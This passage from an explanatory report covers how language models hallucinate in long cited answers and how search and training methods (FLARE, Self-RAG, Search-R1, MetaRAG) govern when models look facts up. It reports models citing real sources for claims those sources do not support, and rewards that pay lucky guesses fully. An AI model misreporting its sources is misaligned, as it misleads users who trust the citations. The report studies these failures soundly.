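The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of thinking longer from that of searching more often, because a model that works longer can do both. It also tests only one model, on a benchmark whose questions require hard-to-find information, so a poor closed-book score was almost inevitable. Even with search and more computation, GPT-5 mini failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly.

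### Long answers that cite their sources

People often ask for explanations that contain dozens of facts, which are harder to grade than a name or a date. Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to test such answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

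For the first three subjects, an automated judge checks the answers like this:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with the source cited for it.
2. A second model searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops once it has enough.
3. The program downloads the full text of the most relevant pages and papers, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages.
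4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether its content supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either part of the last step. The hallucination rate is therefore a share of claims:

$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims extracted and checked}}$$

On programming questions, the judge checks each response for software packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. A single invented function makes the entire response count as hallucinated. This measure differs from the hallucination ratio and the Omniscience rate, which count questions.

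Fan and colleagues could compare results with and without search for only two model families, because the open models had no built-in search and the study's judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned. The averages below combine shares of claims with shares of responses.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
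|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by almost 16 points for GPT-5.2. The rates without search are so high partly because a model has to recall both a detail and the paper or guideline it came from, and a true claim with a wrong citation still counts as a hallucination.

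The researchers chose papers and guidelines published early enough that the models had probably seen them in training, and half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations. Few of the questions depended on recent events, so the models' failures without search mostly involved details they had never learned or couldn't recall.

The rate rose slightly with search for Opus 4.5 on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. Still, search produced no clear benefit in either case.

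Thinking without search helped less overall. It lowered GPT-5's average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with and without thinking. More effort didn't reliably improve results further. On legal questions, the rate for Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort setting, while GPT-5.2's was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. One reason may be that models tend to write longer answers with more citations when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

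Search generally helped, but on the legal questions GPT-5.2 hallucinated less at high effort without search (25.7%) than at its default effort with search (35.6%). Many of these questions resemble bar exam problems, such as whether a court can admit a witness's testimony. They depend on well-known rules that a large model has probably learned, so applying the rules correctly may matter more than looking anything up.

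### Real sources, wrong details

A model with search can find the right document and still misreport it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA's questions are meant to have answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the link worked would miss the mistake.

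The researchers report the two kinds of failure separately for the questions about research papers. Subtracting the share of claims with a bad reference from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support:

| Claims about research papers | Source missing or wrongly identified | Real source, unsupported claim | Real source, supported claim |
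|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that misreported a real source, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2 cited real sources more often and misreported about half of them, down from about two-thirds, but almost half of its claims about research papers still cited a real source that didn't support them.

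Part of the explanation is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. A model may therefore have seen only a title, an abstract or a short excerpt and filled in the rest from memory. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedic pages and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think this may account for much of the difference between the two.

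Even without search, models got references right far more often than details. The researchers suggest this is because references appear online more often. A paper's title occurs in many reference lists, but a particular result may appear only in the paper itself. Similarly, when programming, models invented functions and arguments more often than whole packages.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, its verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The two people agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. An error of this size makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

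Mistakes also carried over between answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose with each turn on the three subjects that required citations. A false step in a reasoning trace affects later steps in the same way, except that here the user has already read the earlier text. On programming questions, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, probably because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

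### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a short-answer test to find out when models abstain and when they make something up. Its 350 questions cover art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they asked identically worded questions about two kinds of subject. Some were real but obscure, such as works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries, or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were artworks and papers that the researchers had invented.

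The models hallucinated more about real but obscure subjects than about invented ones, for which they were more likely to abstain. The researchers' explanation is that an invented artwork has no consistent trace in the training data, so the model can often identify it as unfamiliar. A real but obscure artwork may have left enough traces to make its name seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer, and a guess then has some chance of being right.

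They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives.

With thinking enabled, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on obscure subjects, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often. Whether reasoning helps a model identify questions it can't answer therefore seems to depend on the model.

Search can also help most with obscure questions. A gallery's website may well list the date of a little-known painting, though no search can find the date of one that doesn't exist. A model may guess a painting's date without checking if the name is familiar.

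## How a model decides whether to look something up

A search tool helps only if the model uses it when it lacks a fact. A model under-searches when it answers from memory but needed to search, and over-searches when it looks up a fact it could have recalled correctly. Measures that reduce one error often increase the other, so the right amount of searching depends on how serious each error is.

### When a search pays

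Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right from memory and $q$ of being right after a search. A search costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs $w$. The expected cost is $(1-p)w$ from memory and $c+(1-q)w$ with a search, so searching is cheaper when

$$p<q-\frac{c}{w}$$

If a search costs 1 cent, a wrong answer costs 10 cents, and the model is right 95% of the time after searching, then searching is worth the cost when the model's chance of being right without it is below 85%. This threshold is 0.95 − 0.10, where 0.10 is the cost of a search divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, the threshold rises to 94%.

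| Chance of being right from memory | Expected cost from memory | Expected cost with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 65% | 3.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 85% | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 95% | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

The model has to estimate $p$, its chance of answering correctly from memory, and overconfidence makes it search too rarely. If it overestimates $p$ by 20 percentage points, it stops searching once its true chance reaches 65%, where answering from memory costs 2 cents more on average than searching. Underconfidence is cheaper at these prices, because a needless search wastes at most 1.5 cents, while skipping a needed one can waste up to 8.5 cents.

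### Disagreement and low probability

One proxy for $p$ is how often several answers agree. Yao and colleagues use this in a rule that switches to ReAct when no answer gets at least half the votes. The rule misses errors that every chain repeats, and it can trigger searches that don't help, because the chains may disagree about an inference rather than a fact. The model also has to write several complete chains before the program can decide whether to search.

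Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called FLARE that decides sentence by sentence, using the probabilities of the tokens:

1. The model drafts its next sentence without looking anything up.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least a chosen threshold, the program keeps the sentence.
3. If any token falls below the threshold, the program searches. The query is either the draft with its doubtful words removed or a question about them.
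4. The model rewrites the sentence with the search results in its input.

Removing doubtful words matters because they may be wrong. If the draft contains the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", searching for it may return pages about the wrong university.

FLARE could catch the false date in the example about Jørn Utzon, since a year the model picked arbitrarily is likely to have a low probability. Checking only the final answer would catch the error too late.

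But FLARE relies on low probability being a sign of missing knowledge. A model trained before Bernardo Silva's transfer may assign a high probability to Manchester City as his current club, so FLARE wouldn't search. A word can also have a low probability just because the sentence could continue in several equally good ways, and FLARE would then search needlessly.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on a GPT-3.5 model. On the multi-hop questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, the model got 28.2% right without retrieval, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On StrategyQA, one search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE gave no significant gains on two other datasets, one of open-ended questions that need long explanations and the other of short conversational replies.

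### A trained retrieval signal

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models to produce a special token that indicates whether to retrieve text. The program searches if the probability of "yes", relative to the other options for that token, exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks, which favors searching, and at 0 for a task that required citations.

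GPT-4 first labeled instructions according to whether outside documents would help answer them. A smaller model was trained to imitate these labels, then used to label 150,000 examples. The final model learned to predict the labels along with the ordinary text.

Llama 2 learns from GPT-4's judgments which kinds of request usually benefit from a search. It doesn't directly learn what it knows, because GPT-4 never tested whether Llama 2 could answer from memory. If GPT-4 judges that a question about a famous novel needs no documents, a small model may learn not to search even if it never stored the answer.

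The threshold lets a developer adjust the balance without retraining. When Asai and colleagues raised it so that the model searched less, accuracy fell only a little on claims about public health but more on PopQA questions about obscure subjects. This fits the calculation of when searching is worthwhile, since $q-p$ is larger for facts that a model is unlikely to have stored.

### Learning to search from rewards

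Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to reason first and allows any number of searches. When the model writes a query between two search tags, the program pauses the model, fetches three Wikipedia passages and adds them to the text. The model then continues until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

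The model starts a search by writing a search tag in the text it generates, and no separate measure of confidence is involved. Training changes how likely the model is to write that tag, using a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm excludes the retrieved passages when it adjusts the model, because the model didn't write them. When they were included, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

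A version trained on the same questions without search averaged 27.6%, so learning to search helped. But the reward includes no penalty for searching and is the same for a lucky guess as for an answer supported by evidence, so it doesn't directly discourage searching too much or too little. The number of searches rose during training.

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured unnecessary searches (over-search) and missing ones (under-search) on multi-hop questions. To measure over-search, they asked the model to answer each search query from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have done without 27.7% of its searches, and R1-Searcher, a similar model, without 20.2%. To measure under-search, they checked the steps in which the models didn't search. Search-R1 made errors in 34.0% of these steps, and R1-Searcher in 63%.

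The two error percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of the steps with a search and the other is a share of the steps without one. The under-search figures are also probably too high, since bad reasoning can make a step wrong even when no fact is missing.

Wu and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct response with searches counted only if every token in its queries had a probability above 0.4. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 34.4%, compared with 30.9% under the ordinary reward. Its under-search rate fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while over-search barely changed, from 21.1% to 19.9%. Query probability is only an indirect measure of the need to search, because a model can assign high probability to a query whether or not it needs the result. The condition also doesn't apply to responses without searches, so a lucky guess still earns full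 reward.

### Matching the decision to the model's belief

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, measured more directly whether a model judges itself able to answer. At each step of training, they gave the model the question and its search history, and asked it to say only "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer confidently. The belief score is the difference between the probabilities of the two words:

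$$b=P(\text{Yes})-P(\text{No})$$

The researchers compared this score with what the model did next:

| Belief score | The model searches | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Over-search | Consistent |
| Negative | Consistent | Under-search |

Under-search here means answering despite a negative belief score. Wu and colleagues instead count wrong statements in steps without a search, so a model that is sure of a false claim under-searches by their measure but not by this one.

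In one example, a model trained with another method was asked for the nationality of the guitarist with whom the band Last in Line reunited in 2010. After one search, it had found his name, Vivian Campbell, but not his nationality. It gave "Yes" a probability of 0.32 and "No" 0.68, for a score of −0.36. It still answered "American", which is the band's nationality, although Campbell is Northern Irish.

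MetaRAG adds a small bonus for consistent decisions. If $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is the share of consistent steps, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}\,(1+0.1\,k)$$

A correct response with two consistent steps out of three therefore earns about 1.07, while a wrong response earns nothing, however consistent its steps are. When the researchers also gave the bonus to wrong responses, average accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%.

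MetaRAG also has a program randomly suggest either searching or answering before each decision. The model must reason about whether the suggestion is appropriate, and can reject it.

The table shows averages over seven datasets for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. HiPRAG uses outside models to evaluate searches during training, and GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps.

| Training method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
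|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| MetaRAG without the consistency bonus | 41.9% | 2.14 |

The last two rows suggest that the bonus mainly reduces the number of searches, cutting them by a quarter while leaving accuracy about the same. The check before each decision seems to matter more for accuracy, which fell to 40.4% without it.

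MetaRAG uses 0.28 more searches per question than GiGPO and gets 1.9 percentage points more questions right. The extra searches are worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 0.28 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 15 searches. Dropping the bonus adds 0.54 searches per question and raises accuracy by 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth about 270 searches, and the 0.2-point gain may be due to chance.

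Qi and colleagues also had an outside model, GLM-5.1, judge from the test responses whether the model should have searched again before answering. By this measure, under-search fell from 35.6% with GiGPO to 30.1% with MetaRAG, so the improvement was not limited to MetaRAG's own belief score. But MetaRAG also searches more than GiGPO, which could reduce premature answers by itself.

The method depends on beliefs that are sometimes wrong. In another example, the question asks for a 2004 film starring an English actor from *Kong: Skull Island*. The first search returned the right answer, *Dead Man's Shoes* with Toby Kebbell, and the belief score was nearly +1. The model then searched for Tom Hiddleston's films anyway. Its score stayed near +1 while it searched for the wrong actor, and it eventually gave a wrong answer. A belief score is also unlikely to show that a stored fact is out of date.

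Training a model to search may even weaken its ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. One test of this ability used the probabilities a 7-billion-parameter model assigned to text. The AUROC was 0.595 before training, 0.585 after Search-R1 and 0.602 after MetaRAG, all only modestly better than guessing.

### Five commercial products

Most of these experiments trained small models to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, tested how commercial models use the search tools their developers provide. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, half of each kind:

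- Inside-knowledge questions have widely known answers, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. A model should answer these directly.
- Outside-knowledge questions come from news articles dated November 17 or 18, 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer". Each model answered every question twice, once with a search tool and once without. The instructions for the runs with the tool were to search only for current information or obscure facts the model didn't know.

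The researchers labeled the responses to outside-knowledge questions as aware, unaware or neutral. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the reason given for a correct answer was sound.

| Response to an outside-knowledge question | Label if search was available | Label if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and answered correctly | Aware | – |
| Searched, then answered wrongly or abstained | Neutral | – |
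| Answered correctly from memory with a sound reason | Neutral | Aware |
| Answered correctly from memory without a sound reason | Unaware | Neutral |
| Answered wrongly from memory | Unaware | Unaware |
| Abstained without searching | Unaware | Aware |

The Net Awareness Score (NAS) is the number of aware responses minus the number of unaware ones, divided by the number of questions. It ranges from −1 to 1. The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) applies to inside-knowledge questions when search is available. A correct answer with a sound reason and no search earns a point, while a search or an abstention loses one, and the total is divided by the number of questions.

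With search available, the results were:

| Model | Searched on inside questions | Searched on outside questions | Outside questions right | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 26% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unknown | Unknown | 59% | – | – |

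GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on nearly all the questions that needed it and almost none of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 questions that needed outside information, and answered 38 of those correctly. Of the other 152, it abstained on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. The abstentions suggest that it often recognized that it was missing a fact but didn't search for it. Counting these abstentions as unaware is debatable, and it accounts for much of Mistral's low NAS.

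Without search, all five models answered at least 98.5% of the inside questions correctly. Their results on the outside questions were:

| Model | Right | Abstained | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 43% | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 77% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | 0.61 |

The models abstained on at most 0.5% of the inside questions, so they could evidently tell the two kinds apart to some extent. But when they attempted an outside question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Some questions contained details that revealed the answer, such as a price typical of gold in the question about the precious metal.

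The wording of a question also affected whether models searched. About 58% of the outside questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 inside questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the outside questions with these cues and 82% of those without. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small. Models that appear to recognize missing knowledge are therefore partly responding to words that suggest recent news.

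Technical faults further limit the comparison. The program recorded a search for every Gemini response, so we can't tell when Gemini actually searched. GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search sparingly. Claude 3.5 Haiku often abstained after apparently searching, sometimes because it took the date in a question to be in the future. The search results may never have reached its final answer. The judge of reasons also greatly lowered the KIS. Without that judge, GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral all scored at least 0.97.

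These models are no longer current. The test contrasts textbook facts with specific details from news reports and omits the harder case of facts that have changed.

### The cost of needless searches

Search results can make an answer worse. Asai and colleagues compared ChatGPT answering from memory with ChatGPT given retrieved documents for every question. The documents raised accuracy on obscure PopQA questions from 29.3% to 50.8%, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA and from 70.1% to 54.7% on claims about public health. When $q$ is below $p$, searching isn't worthwhile even if it takes no extra time or compute.

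Searching too often can lower accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues made FLARE search more often, its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once it searched for more than 60% of sentences, and its accuracy on StrategyQA fell beyond 50%. *AutoSearch* (2026) describes a similar test in which Qwen2.5-14B had to search a fixed number of times. One search was nearly enough for the single-hop questions in Natural Questions. On the multi-hop questions in Bamboogle, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell.

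A model can over-search even on a question that needs a search. *SAAS* (2026) separates two measures of over-searching: the share of questions answerable from memory on which the model still searches, and the share of individual searches whose results only match what the model would have answered anyway. Neither measure counts confirming an answer as a benefit, although a user may reasonably want a source for a drug dose the model could have given from memory.

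*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. The second effect was stronger in reasoning models and when search results were noisy. A page on a related subject may give a model enough material for a plausible answer when no true answer exists. Models declined to answer significantly more often when the results contained evidence against an answer, but a search for something that doesn't exist often returns none.
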